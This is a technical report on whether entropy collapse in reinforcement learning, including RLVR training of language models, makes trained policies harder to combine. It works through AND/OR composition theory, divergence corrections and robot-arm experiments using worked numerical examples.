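# Policy entropy collapse and the ability to combine reinforcement-learned policies

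## What policy entropy is and what it means to combine policies

Policy entropy measures how widely an AI system spreads its probability over its possible next actions. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions, and a score shapes what it does later. Long training of this kind often lowers policy entropy, so the system becomes more certain of each choice. Does the system then also become harder to combine with one trained for a different goal?

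Combining policies is attractive because it reduces the number of training runs. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) wanted robot arms that could pursue any subset of a list of goals. The number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of goals, and ten goals have 1,023 non-empty subsets. Training one policy per goal and combining them later takes ten training runs instead of 1,023.

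### Policies, rewards and values

A robot at a junction of three corridors is looking for its charger. Reaching the charger earns 10 points and every step costs 1. Corridors A and B get there in two steps and corridor C in five, and none of them has side doors. The points are the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, or *state*. For example, the robot's policy could be to choose A half the time, B half the time and never C. The *Q-function* gives the expected return (the total reward still to come) after taking a particular action in a state, so Q is 8 for A, 8 for B and 5 for C. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state before the robot chooses an action. At the junction, it is 8 for a robot that sticks to A and B, and 7 for one that picks a corridor at random.

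A language model can be described in the same terms. It writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *From r to Q* (2024) treats all the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, whose only effect is to add that token to the text. The policy is the probability the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual training setup more coarsely, with the whole response as a single action and one reward at the end. Both descriptions are correct, but the difference matters later in this report because the reward is for the whole response, while sampling, and usually any combining of policies, happens token by token.

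### Entropy in numbers

The entropy of a set of options with probabilities p is H = −Σ p log p, measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one option is certain. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats, and four tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have about 0.17. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 4 in the first case and roughly 1.2 in the second.

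Training logs usually report a language model's entropy as an average over all the tokens it generates. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes this average from the entropy of the complete response. A 1,000-token response at 0.17 nats per token has about 170 nats in total. A model can therefore be nearly certain at almost every step and still have an enormous number of possible responses, though many of them may differ only in wording.

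*Entropy collapse* is a large fall in policy entropy during training, to a level where the model nearly always makes the same choices. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that some decline is desirable, since a model that learns to avoid wrong answers has fewer responses to choose from. Yu and colleagues show that average token entropy equals the success rate times the entropy on successful responses, plus the failure rate times the entropy on failed ones. In an invented example where successes average 0.3 nats and failures 0.6, raising the success rate from 30% to 80% lowers the overall average from 0.51 to 0.36 without removing any correct responses. The example assumes that failures have higher entropy, which was true of the maths-trained models that Yu and colleagues tested at the end of all twelve training runs, although they ran each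 configuration only once. A fall in entropy is harmful for combining policies when it removes usable alternatives, and average entropy alone cannot show whether that has happened.

### Objectives that pay for spread

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward and nothing else. The entropy-regularised version adds a bonus for staying spread out. At each step the policy collects r + αH, where α, the *temperature*, sets how much a nat of entropy is worth in reward. As Haarnoja and colleagues set out, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

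π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

Here Q also includes future entropy bonuses, which are zero in corridors without side doors. At α = 1, the robot should take A and B with probability 0.49 each and C with probability 0.02. At α = 10, the probabilities are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27. As α approaches zero, so does the probability of C, but A and B remain equally likely because the objective favours neither.

Language-model training more often penalises distance from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log of the ratio between its probability and the reference model's. With a coefficient β on the penalty, the objective for a response y is the expected value of R(y) minus β times the KL divergence, and its optimum is

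π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimal policy by differentiating the objective with respect to π(y), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, then setting R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ to zero and solving for π(y). The solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(R(y)/β) and renormalises, so the exact optimum keeps some probability on every action the reference model allows. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the KL penalty into an entropy bonus plus a term for each action's likelihood under the reference model, so the KL-regularised and entropy-regularised objectives coincide when the reference is uniform.

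### Low entropy and soft optimality

A policy that exactly optimises either objective is *soft-optimal*, which is different from having high entropy. A soft-optimal policy's log-probabilities carry information about how good each action is. In the entropy-regularised case, α times the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their Q-values.

Suppose corridor B gets longer, so that the Q-values are 8, 5 and 5. At α = 0.5, the soft-optimal policy takes A with probability 0.995 and has an entropy of only about 0.03 nats. Its probabilities still preserve the difference in value between A and B, because their log-ratio is 6, and multiplying that by α gives the true difference of 3. At the original junction, where A and B are equally good, a robot that takes A 98% of the time and each of the others 1% also has low entropy (0.11 nats). But because it takes B and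 C equally often, its probabilities don't show that B is as good as A. A robot that picks uniformly at random has the highest possible entropy, but its probabilities contain no information about the corridors.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) describes how plain reward maximisation could produce a policy like the second robot's. In an idealised one-step problem, each outcome receives a push equal to its current probability times its *advantage*, which is how far its reward exceeds the average. If the robot currently takes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average return is 7.4 and both A and B have an advantage of 0.6, but A gets a push of 0.30 and B only 0.18, so the ratio of A to B grows even though they are equally good. The paper calls the resulting collapse inevitable, which seems too strong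 for exact ties. By its own equation, the push fades as the worse options lose probability, because the average then approaches the reward of the good ones. A KL penalty also counteracts the drift, since at the exact optimum of the penalised objective, two equally rewarded responses keep the ratio they had in the reference model.

Soft optimality is also meaningful only for the reward used in training, at a known temperature. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) proves that any language model is soft-optimal for *some* reward, which one can roughly recover from the model's own output scores.

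### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

For language models, these issues arise in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of models, introduced the name for a method that replaces a learned model of human preferences with a function that checks, for example, whether a maths answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes the standard objective as a reward of 0 or 1 minus a KL penalty. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO). Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network to estimate values. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO drops this network and takes its baseline from a group of sampled answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct,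 those two get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Even with its KL penalty switched on, GRPO does not settle on the soft-optimal policy given above. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived the policy it does settle on, ignoring the clipping that limits each update. This policy differs because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the rewards, and because the penalty as GRPO implements it behaves like a KL divergence taken in the opposite direction. With groups of two, the policy depends only on which of the two rewards is larger, not on the size of the gap. So one cannot assume that a GRPO-trained model's log-probabilities measure how good each token is, whatever the model's entropy.

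### Three ways to combine policies

*Adding Q-functions* is the method that Haarnoja and colleagues analyzed. Say the robot has a second goal, keeping clear of people, with Q-values of 2, 7 and 7 for A, B and C. Averaging these with the charger's 8, 8 and 5 gives 5, 7.5 and 6, so the robot should take B. This is AND composition, which combines policies to serve a weighted average of their rewards. OR composition aims for any one of several goals, using a maximum or soft maximum of the rewards, and requires different mathematics. The averaged Q-function is exact at a single junction but too optimistic over a longer route, because each Q-function is calculated as if the robot will pursue only that goal from then on.

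*Multiplying next-token probabilities* needs no Q-functions. Two language models with the same vocabulary read the same text, and each token is sampled from a weighted geometric average of their probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Statisticians call this logarithmic opinion pooling. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026), a paper on robot teams, proves that the combined distribution minimises the weighted sum of KL divergences from itself to the members' distributions. It calls the behaviour "zero-forcing", because an option keeps probability only if all the members give it some. If both policies are soft-optimal at the same temperature, multiplying them is equivalent to adding their Q-functions. In the corridor example at α = 1, both methods give B a probability of 0.77, C 0.17 and A 0.06. If the 98%-A robot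 replaces the soft-optimal charger policy, B drops to 0.36, level with C, and A rises to 0.29, even though A is by far the worst corridor for avoiding people.

*Averaging weights* combines the networks' parameters directly. The difference between a model's weights after and before training on a task is a *task vector*, and *model merging* means building one model by adding or averaging the task vectors of several. Interpolating between two checkpoints of a single run is the same operation, with an adjustable fraction λ of one set of weights added to 1 − λ of the other. Lambert mentions Cohere's Command A as a product of merged specialists. He also describes a newer practice, outside these three methods, in which a developer trains specialists by reinforcement learning and then combines them through further training, by teaching one student model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 had nine such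 teachers and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

The entropy argument comes from the first method. It applies to the second only to the extent that the models' probabilities behave like exponentiated Q-values. The derivation does not apply to the third, because merging does not use action probabilities and the merged network's output is not a fixed function of the original networks' outputs. Whether the argument's conclusion holds for the second and third methods needs to be tested.

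### The argument in steps

1. AND composition works well where the policies overlap, meaning that each gives real probability to actions the other favours.
2. Low entropy removes overlap.
3. Long RLVR lowers entropy.
4. So *composition error*, the gap between a combined policy and the one that training directly on the combined goal would give, should grow with the compute spent on reinforcement learning.

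The first two steps come from Haarnoja and colleagues, who bound the error in terms of the Rényi divergence between the policies (a measure of how little two distributions overlap, which is infinite when they share no possible outcome). The third comes from work on language models. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) cites consistent reports of rapid entropy loss under GRPO-style training. According to the theoretical analysis in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), output diversity declines for as long as training runs without a KL penalty. The fourth step is an inference from combining the two literatures, and neither group of researchers makes it.

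Step 2 does not always hold. Two models that both put 0.99 on the same token have almost no entropy, yet their distributions overlap almost completely. Low entropy causes problems when the models are certain of different things, and how often that happens with two models trained from the same starting point is an empirical question.

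## The case that combining policies requires high entropy

The first two steps of the argument rest on a proof and a remark by Haarnoja and colleagues. The proof bounds the error in the average of two soft-optimal Q-functions, and the remark applies that bound to deterministic policies, which always make the same choice in the same state.

### Why the averaged Q-function is too optimistic

Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the soft-optimal Q-functions for two rewards, r₁ and r₂, and let the combined task have the average reward, ½(r₁ + r₂). The proposed method uses Q_Σ = ½(Q₁ + Q₂) in place of Q_C, the Q-function that training on the combined task would give.

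Every soft-optimal Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which splits the return into the reward now and the value of wherever the action leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. V is the soft value function, a smoothed maximum of the Q-values:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The sum is over actions. The paper uses integrals instead because its robots have a continuous range of actions, but the algebra is the same. As the temperature α approaches zero, V approaches the largest Q-value. At higher temperatures, V also includes the bonus for keeping the policy spread out.

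Averaging the Bellman equations of the two tasks gives

Q_Σ(s,a) = ½(r₁ + r₂) + γ E[½V₁(s′) + ½V₂(s′)]

The immediate reward is correct. The optimism described in the previous section comes from the second term, because V₁ and V₂ are each calculated as if the robot pursued a single goal from s′ onwards.

The size of the error at one state follows from the form of the soft-optimal policy, which implies Q₁ = V₁ + α log π₁ and likewise for the other task. Substituting both into the soft maximum of Q_Σ gives

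V_Σ(s) = ½V₁(s) + ½V₂(s) + α log Σ √(π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s))

The sum on the right measures overlap. It equals 1 when the two policies are identical and 0 when they share no action, and otherwise it lies in between. Its logarithm is therefore never positive, and V_Σ can never exceed the average of V₁ and V₂. The shortfall is

g(s) = −α log Σ √(π₁(a|s) π₂(a|s))

The Rényi divergence of order ½, written D½, is −2 times the logarithm of the same sum, so g is α/2 times the divergence.

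Haarnoja and colleagues complete the proof by induction. They start from Q_Σ and repeatedly apply the Bellman equation for the combined reward, which converges to Q_C from any bounded starting point. The first application lowers the estimate by the discounted expected shortfall at the next state. Later applications cannot raise it, because lower estimates at future states cannot produce a higher estimate at the current state. Q_Σ is therefore at least as large as Q_C for every state and action.

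### The bound and the remark about deterministic policies

To limit how far the estimate can fall, the proof assumes the worst at every later state and subtracts the largest correction that any action could incur. This gives a ceiling C* on the overestimate:

C*(s,a) = γ E[g(s′) + max C*(s′,a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The true value Q_C then lies between Q_Σ − C* and Q_Σ. The equation for C* has the form of an ordinary Bellman equation with the shortfall in the place of the reward, so C* is the score of an adversary that steers the robot towards states where the two policies disagree most. The paper's main text puts the full divergence into this equation, while its appendix derives half of it, so the bound as stated is twice as loose as it needs to be. Both versions are for α = 1. The paper calls the extension to other temperatures straightforward, and it is, but it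 places an α in front of the divergence, which matters a great deal below.

A Q-function can be inaccurate and still lead to good choices, so a second theorem bounds the loss from acting on Q_Σ. The combined policy's value is at least Q_C − D*, where D* adds up C* along the combined policy's own path:

D*(s,a) = γ E[C*(s′,a′) + D*(s′,a′)]

Haarnoja and colleagues interpret this as a bound that becomes tight when the two policies agree in the states that the combined policy visits. This interpretation is a little generous, because C* still contains the adversary's maximum, so disagreement in other states also affects the bound.

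Their claim about entropy follows from the divergence. Two different deterministic policies share no action in at least one state, so their overlap there is zero and the divergence is infinite, which they say "suggests that they are poorly suited for composition". They expect maximum-entropy training to produce policies that combine much better, because highly stochastic policies have wider distributions and therefore overlap more. They add that two policies can also be compatible if the choices that matter for each make no difference to the other.

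The remark is weaker than it sounds because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the loss, and an infinite bound provides no guarantee. Haarnoja and colleagues call the bound "likely quite loose". Determining how the error changes as entropy falls requires an equation for the error itself.

### The exact correction

Their paper ends by asking whether one could derive a correction to the combined Q-function. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, did so a year later, for any pair of weights b and 1 − b:

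Q_C = bQ₁ + (1 − b)Q₂ − C_b

C_b(s,a) = −αγ E[log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^b π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) exp(−C_b(s′,a′)/α)]

The induction is the same as before, except that it doesn't replace every future correction with its maximum. The exponential factor accounts for future corrections more accurately. A later action with a large correction gets little weight in the sum, because a policy trained on the combined task would avoid it.

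If the task ends after the next action, the correction inside the sum is zero. For equal weights and no discounting, the expression then reduces to −α log Σ √(π₁π₂), which is the shortfall g from above. So g, which was only part of a bound before, is the exact error for a single step.

The correction of Hunt and colleagues extends to any number of policies, and *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) generalises it to rewards that combine the original ones in other ways. In practice, the difficulty is learning C_b. In principle this needs no data beyond what the two original policies needed, but it requires training another network that covers every weighting b, and C_b becomes harder to estimate with more than two tasks.

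### A worked example

Suppose a robot is in a room with three levers, L, R and M, and pulling any of them ends the episode. L gives a reward of 1 on the first task and 0 on the second, R gives 0 on the first and 1 on the second, and M gives 0.8 on both. The combined task averages the two rewards, so L and R give 0.5 each and M gives 0.8, which makes M the best choice.

At α = 1, the policy for the first task takes L, R and M with probabilities of 0.46, 0.17 and 0.37. The policy for the second task swaps the probabilities of L and R. The overlap is 2√(0.46 × 0.17) + 0.37, or about 0.93, and its negative logarithm is 0.07. Comparing soft values gives the same answer without the formula. The room's soft value is 1.78 on each task separately and 1.71 on the combined task, so averaging the separate values overestimates the combined value by 0.07.

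The table repeats the calculation at lower temperatures.

| α | Entropy of each policy (nats) | Average of the separate values | True combined value | Overestimate | Divergence D½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 40 |

The divergence grows almost tenfold between the last two rows and will keep growing without limit. The overestimate has stopped. The reason is that a soft-optimal policy's log-probabilities are Q-values divided by α. At low temperatures, dividing α by ten multiplies the log of the overlap by ten, and the α in front of the logarithm cancels the change. As α approaches zero, the overestimate approaches

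½ max Q₁ + ½ max Q₂ − max ½(Q₁ + Q₂)

which here is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Each policy expects to earn 1 on its own task, while the best compromise earns 0.8.

In this example, the error almost triples as entropy falls, but the whole increase happens while each policy still has a fair amount of entropy, at least 0.37 nats. Lowering entropy from there to almost zero does not increase the error further, and the unrounded error is slightly higher at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.01. If long reinforcement learning affected a policy the way a falling temperature does, this theory would predict that composition error rises and then levels off.

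How high it levels off depends on the rewards. If M gave a reward of only 0.5 on each task, no lever would be a useful compromise and the limit would be 0.5. If M gave a reward of 1 on both, the limit would be zero, even though the policies would still differ. The first policy would split its choices between L and M, and the second between R and M, so the divergence would settle at 1.39 and the overestimate would be only 0.69α. We therefore can't tell from divergence alone how much reward is at stake.

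*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no entropy term. For positive weights, the weighted sum of the separate Q-functions again overestimates the true one, because the average of two maxima is never less than the maximum of the average. The gap is again finite, and is at most the largest error that a single step can introduce, divided by 1 − γ. By contrast, Haarnoja and colleagues wrote in 2018 that without entropy regularisation one could give no guarantee about how close the averaged Q-function is to the true one.

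All of this assumes soft-optimal policies, or exact Q-functions. The cancellation works because the log-probabilities grow in proportion to 1/α and preserve the differences in value. It may fail for a policy whose probabilities became extreme for some other reason, such as the policy of the robot in the previous section, which took corridor A 98% of the time although B was equally good. The formula g can still be computed for such a policy, but it no longer measures an error. This matters for methods that have only the probabilities, such as multiplying the next-token probabilities of language models.

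### How errors add up over many steps

Averaging is exact for the levers, as it is at the corridor junction, because no further decisions follow. Their combined Q-function is (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) at every temperature, and the error of 0.2 is in the value of *being in the room*. Some practical systems keep to this safe case. *Lever* (2026), a method for reusing trained policies, combines them by weighted sums of Q-values and runs its main experiments with the discount factor set to zero, so that Q-values depend only on the immediate reward.

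An error in the room's value does harm when the robot could have gone elsewhere. Suppose the robot must first choose between entering the room and leaving by an exit that gives a reward of 0.9 on both tasks. At α = 0.01 and with no discounting, each policy favors entering, because the room's value is 1 on its own task. The averaged Q-function therefore assigns 1 to entering and 0.9 to leaving. The combined policy enters more than 99.99% of the time, pulls M and receives 0.8. A policy trained on the combined task would leave more than 99.99% of the time and receive 0.9.

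The two original policies agree completely at the entrance, so their divergence there is zero. The mistake comes entirely from a disagreement one step later, so checking whether two policies overlap in the current state is not enough. One step before the entrance, the exact correction of Hunt and colleagues is 0.1, the difference between the 1 that averaging predicts and the 0.9 that is available. The 2018 bound gives 0.2 because it assumes an adversary that always walks into the room.

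At α = 1, the combined policy nearly matches the directly trained one on the same choice, entering with a probability of 0.71 compared with 0.69. The theory predicts this benefit of high entropy. But both policies spend much of their time pulling levers at random, and the combined one earns only 0.70 on average, less than the 0.80 that the low-entropy combination earns despite its mistake. Composition error measures how close a combined policy comes to a directly trained one *at the same temperature*, and at a high temperature the directly trained policy may perform poorly.

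Urain, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*, work backwards from the end of a fixed-length task to show how the error builds up. On the last step, the averaged Q-function is exact. One step earlier, it is wrong by the expected log-overlap of the two policies on the final step. At each earlier step, the existing error enters the next soft maximum along with a new overlap term. They conclude that the error grows with task length and shrinks with the overlap, and that combined controllers should do worse where a robot has to plan far ahead.

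A growing overestimate doesn't always mean a growing loss, though. If the robot returns to the same three levers after every pull, forever, with γ = 0.99 and a temperature near zero, each task on its own is worth 100 and the combined task is worth 80, so averaging overestimates the value of the room by 20. The combined policy still pulls M every time, which is optimal, because the overestimate is the same for all three levers. The bound in the second theorem of Haarnoja and colleagues adds up C* at every step, so it allows for a loss of about 1,960, although the best possible return is 80 and the actual loss is zero. An overestimate does damage only when it *differs* between the available actions, as with the room and the exit. Hunt and colleagues built several "tricky" tasks on this pattern, and plain averaging did poorly on them.

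The total reward also limits how far errors can accumulate. Consider two tasks that each give a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, as in RLVR, with a temperature close to zero. Each task's separate value is at most 1. On the combined task, a model could always ignore one goal and still get half of the other's value. The averaged value can therefore exceed the true one by at most 0.5, however long the response is. A loss of 0.5 would still be severe when the maximum reward is 1.

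### The pushing experiments

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested composition in simulation. A planar arm had to push a cylinder to one of four lines on a table: left (x = −1), middle (x = 0), right (x = 1) or bottom (y = −1). Combining "left" with "bottom" should send the cylinder to the bottom-left corner, and "bottom" can be combined with "middle" or "right" in the same way.

The researchers compared three learning algorithms. Soft Q-learning (SQL) is designed to learn the soft-optimal policy and can represent action distributions of almost any shape. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) learns a Q-function and a network that outputs a single action, the one with the highest Q-value. Normalized advantage functions (NAF) restrict the Q-function to a quadratic in the action, so a formula gives the best action directly. For each algorithm, the researchers averaged the Q-functions of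 two single-goal policies and extracted a new policy from the average. This took a short round of further training on data from the original runs for SQL and DDPG, while NAF needed only its formula. For comparison, they also trained a policy directly on each combined goal.

The table gives the distance from the cylinder to its goal, so lower is better.

| Task | SQL | DDPG | NAF |
|---|---|---|---|
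| Left | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.06 ± 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.07 ± 0.08 | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.00 |
| Right | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.10 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| Bottom | 0.08 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.08 |
| Bottom-left, trained directly | 0.11 ± 0.11 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| Bottom-left, combined | 0.11 ± 0.05 | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.16 ± 0.00 |
| Bottom-middle, trained directly | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.08 |
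| Bottom-middle, combined | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| Bottom-right, trained directly | 0.18 ± 0.17 | 0.14 ± 0.06 | 0.15 ± 0.06 |
| Bottom-right, combined | 0.15 ± 0.14 | 0.09 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.21 |

Composition clearly worked. In eight of the nine comparisons, the combined policy came at least as close to the goal as the policy trained directly for that goal. Extracting a policy from an averaged Q-function also took almost no time, while training one from scratch took orders of magnitude more gradient steps and new experience. When the researchers tried to learn a combined task from the old data alone, without averaging, soft Q-learning did not converge in a reasonable time.

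However, the results are weak evidence about entropy. The average distance for the three combined policies is 0.12 with SQL and 0.13 with DDPG, and the spreads on the individual results are often about as large as the results. On the bottom-right goal, the DDPG combination did better than the SQL one. NAF had both the best and the worst combination in the table. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute its failures to the shape of its policies, which are single-peaked Gaussians, and not to a lack of entropy.

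They acknowledge the problem, writing that "even the DDPG Q-functions can be composed reasonably" on simple problems like this one, although DDPG is the limiting case α = 0, which their analysis doesn't cover. The finite limit in the three-lever example makes this unsurprising. The task was also favourable because pushing a cylinder to x = −1 leaves y completely free, so a perfect compromise exists and the overestimate should be close to zero at low temperatures.

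Another reason is probably that the experiment averaged Q-functions. A deterministic policy for x = −1 settles on an arbitrary y and doesn't indicate that other values would work equally well, but its Q-function still can. In the SQL runs, one of the two single-goal policies never pushed the cylinder near the corner where the lines cross, yet the combined policy pushed it there. This supports the explanation, because the Q-functions contained the necessary information even though the places that single-goal policy reached did not reveal it.

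If that is right, the infinite divergence between deterministic policies is mainly a problem for someone who has kept the policies but not the Q-functions. Many training methods, however, never produce Q-functions. *Lever* has to use an approximation for policies trained by PPO, which provide no Q-value for each action. GRPO provides even less information because it has no value network.

### The robot experiments

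The physical tests used a Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints. With soft Q-learning, the arm learned to press one Lego block onto another in about two hours, and the finished policy succeeded in all 20 trials. Haarnoja and colleagues then trained a second policy to steer around a fixed obstacle and combined it with the stacking policy. They ran each of the three policies ten times with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy brought the block close to its target but never stacked it. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in 30% of the trials. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials.

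This shows that adding soft Q-functions can work on real hardware, but it doesn't test whether high entropy was necessary. The researchers compared SQL with DDPG and NAF on the Sawyer only for learning speed. SQL learned to reach a target in about ten minutes, and the other two were much slower. They don't report combining DDPG policies on the robot, or training a policy directly on stacking and avoidance together. The two policies were also compatible from the start, because the avoidance policy's reward included a term for moving towards the target block.

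Urain and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison between spread-out and deterministic components. They tested three methods for moving a seven-joint KUKA arm to a target without hitting obstacles or its own joint limits. In two established methods, artificial potential fields and Riemannian motion policies, each component outputs a single acceleration, and these are added. In the new method, each component is a probability distribution over accelerations, and the arm uses the acceleration with the highest product of probabilities. With a single obstacle, all three methods reached a target position in all 100 attempts. When obstacles formed a cage, the product method succeeded 89 times, Riemannian motion policies 55 times and potential fields 43 times. In a harder cage, they succeeded 46, 5 and 4 times, respectively.

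The experiment helps explain why spread is useful, but it doesn't show how training affects entropy, because these components were designed by hand. The obstacle component assigns equal probability to every acceleration that turns sharply enough away from the obstacle, so the component that heads for the target determines the choice among them. Urain and colleagues show that the potential-field method is equivalent to multiplying Gaussians centred on each component's preferred action. Widening those Gaussians would raise their entropy, but each would still favour one action, and none could represent a whole range of actions as equally acceptable.

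## The case that policies can be combined without high entropy

In the lever room, averaging failed because each Q-function was calculated as if the robot would pull the best lever for one task after entering. Other ways of combining policies avoid this mistake, and their proofs hold even for deterministic policies. But they cover fewer kinds of task or need more information about each policy.

### OR composition

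Todorov proved one such result in 2009 in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*. In his setting, a controller chooses a probability distribution over next states. It incurs a running cost for every state it visits and a control cost equal to the KL divergence between its chosen distribution and the one the system would follow without control. When it reaches a boundary state, it incurs a final cost and the task ends. The KL cost acts like an entropy bonus and makes the Bellman equation linear in the exponentiated values.

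The same thing happens in this report's notation if every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting:

exp(Q(s,a)/α) = exp(r(s,a)/α) · Σ exp(Q(s′,a′)/α)

The sum is over the next action a′. Suppose two tasks have the same transitions and the same reward at every step except the last. Away from the end, both exponentiated Q-functions then solve the same linear equation, so any weighted sum of them solves it too. This gives

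Q_OR = α log(w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α))

which is the exact Q-function for a task whose final reward is the same soft maximum of the two final rewards. The result holds at every positive temperature, however little the policies overlap.

The combined policy is a mixture of the old ones. In each state, policy k gets a weight proportional to w_k exp(V_k(s)/α), so the policy better placed to reach its goal has more influence. Mixing adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, so an action remains possible if either policy allows it. Two policies with infinite Rényi divergence can therefore be mixed without loss. Todorov tried this on a simulated two-joint arm with two targets. Which target the arm went to depended on where it started, and it could change targets if something pushed it off course.

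van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carried the result over to Q-functions and followed it down to zero temperature. They assume deterministic transitions, no discounting, and rewards that differ only in the goal states. As α approaches zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary one, and the combined Q-function is simply the larger of the two at each action. This makes sense, because the best route to either of two goals must be the best route to one of them.

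They tested it in a video game in which an agent sees only pixels and collects objects of two shapes and three colours. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. Taking the larger Q-value at each step produced an agent that went to the nearest object of either colour, with no further training. They also had difficulty training a single policy that kept both options, because it was extremely random at a high temperature and lost some of the options at a low one. Learning each goal separately and combining the results was far easier. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that components should have high entropy before they are combined.

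### What falling temperature does to the weights

Even here, lowering the temperature makes the policy less random but also makes it harder to interpolate smoothly between tasks, a trade-off that van Niekerk and colleagues describe. A weight w shifts its Q-function by α log w, where α is the temperature. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore favour the first goal by 2.2α, which is worth 2.2 points of reward at α = 1 but only 0.022 at α = 0.01. At low temperatures, the weights only affect the choice between goals of almost equal value. Todorov observed the same effect in his arm model, which switched between targets when they were far apart and the final costs were steep. Moving the targets closer or making the final costs less steep would have let it interpolate.

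The task also changes with the temperature. In the lever room, the equally weighted soft maximum of L's two rewards, 1 and 0, is 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.93 at α = 0.1, and it approaches 1 as α goes to 0. R's values are the same. The compromise lever M gives 0.8 at every temperature, so it is the best choice at α = 1 and the worst at α = 0.1. At very high temperatures the soft maximum approaches the plain average, and OR composition turns into AND composition. The theorem is exact at every temperature, but a user who wants a compromise gets one only if the temperature is high.

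Haarnoja and colleagues considered OR composition much less useful for robots than AND composition. A robot that must reach a target *or* avoid an obstacle can succeed by standing still, because that avoids the obstacle.

The assumption that each action has a certain outcome is also essential. Suppose a trapdoor drops the robot beside one of two chargers with equal probability, and one charger gives a reward of 1 only on the first task and the other only on the second. The trapdoor is worth 0.5 on each task, but 1 to a robot that can use either charger. If a nearby door gives 0.7 on both tasks, a robot that takes the larger of the two tasks' Q-values for each action chooses the door, even though the trapdoor is better.

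### AND, OR and NOT without entropy

Van Niekerk and colleagues also tried AND composition without entropy, by averaging the Q-functions for blue objects and for squares. The agent was good at finding the blue square, although it behaved suboptimally near beige squares. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) explains that ordinary Q-functions are not enough for AND composition because each reflects only the nearest or most valuable goal. If two tasks share a goal but each has a closer one of its own, neither Q-function has any information about the shared goal.

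Their solution is an *extended* Q-function, which has the intended goal as an additional input. It gives the return from taking an action and then heading for goal g, with a penalty for ending anywhere else that is too large for any detour to be worthwhile. The combination rules are then simple:

- AND takes the smaller of the two extended values for each goal and action.
- OR takes the larger.
- NOT adds the values from a task in which every goal gives its highest reward to those from a task in which every goal gives its lowest, and subtracts the original task's values.

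The robot acts by choosing the goal and action with the highest combined value. Combining tasks with AND is stricter than the weighted average used in the rest of this report, because a goal scores well only if it satisfies both tasks.

The theorem has the same assumptions as the one for OR composition: shared deterministic transitions and rewards that differ only at the goals. A complete Boolean algebra, in which all the usual laws of logic hold, also requires the reward at the goals to have only two possible values. The proof requires no entropy. Because transitions are deterministic, the best route to a given goal is the same on every task. The extended value is therefore the reward accumulated along that route plus the reward at the goal, and only the reward at the goal depends on the task.

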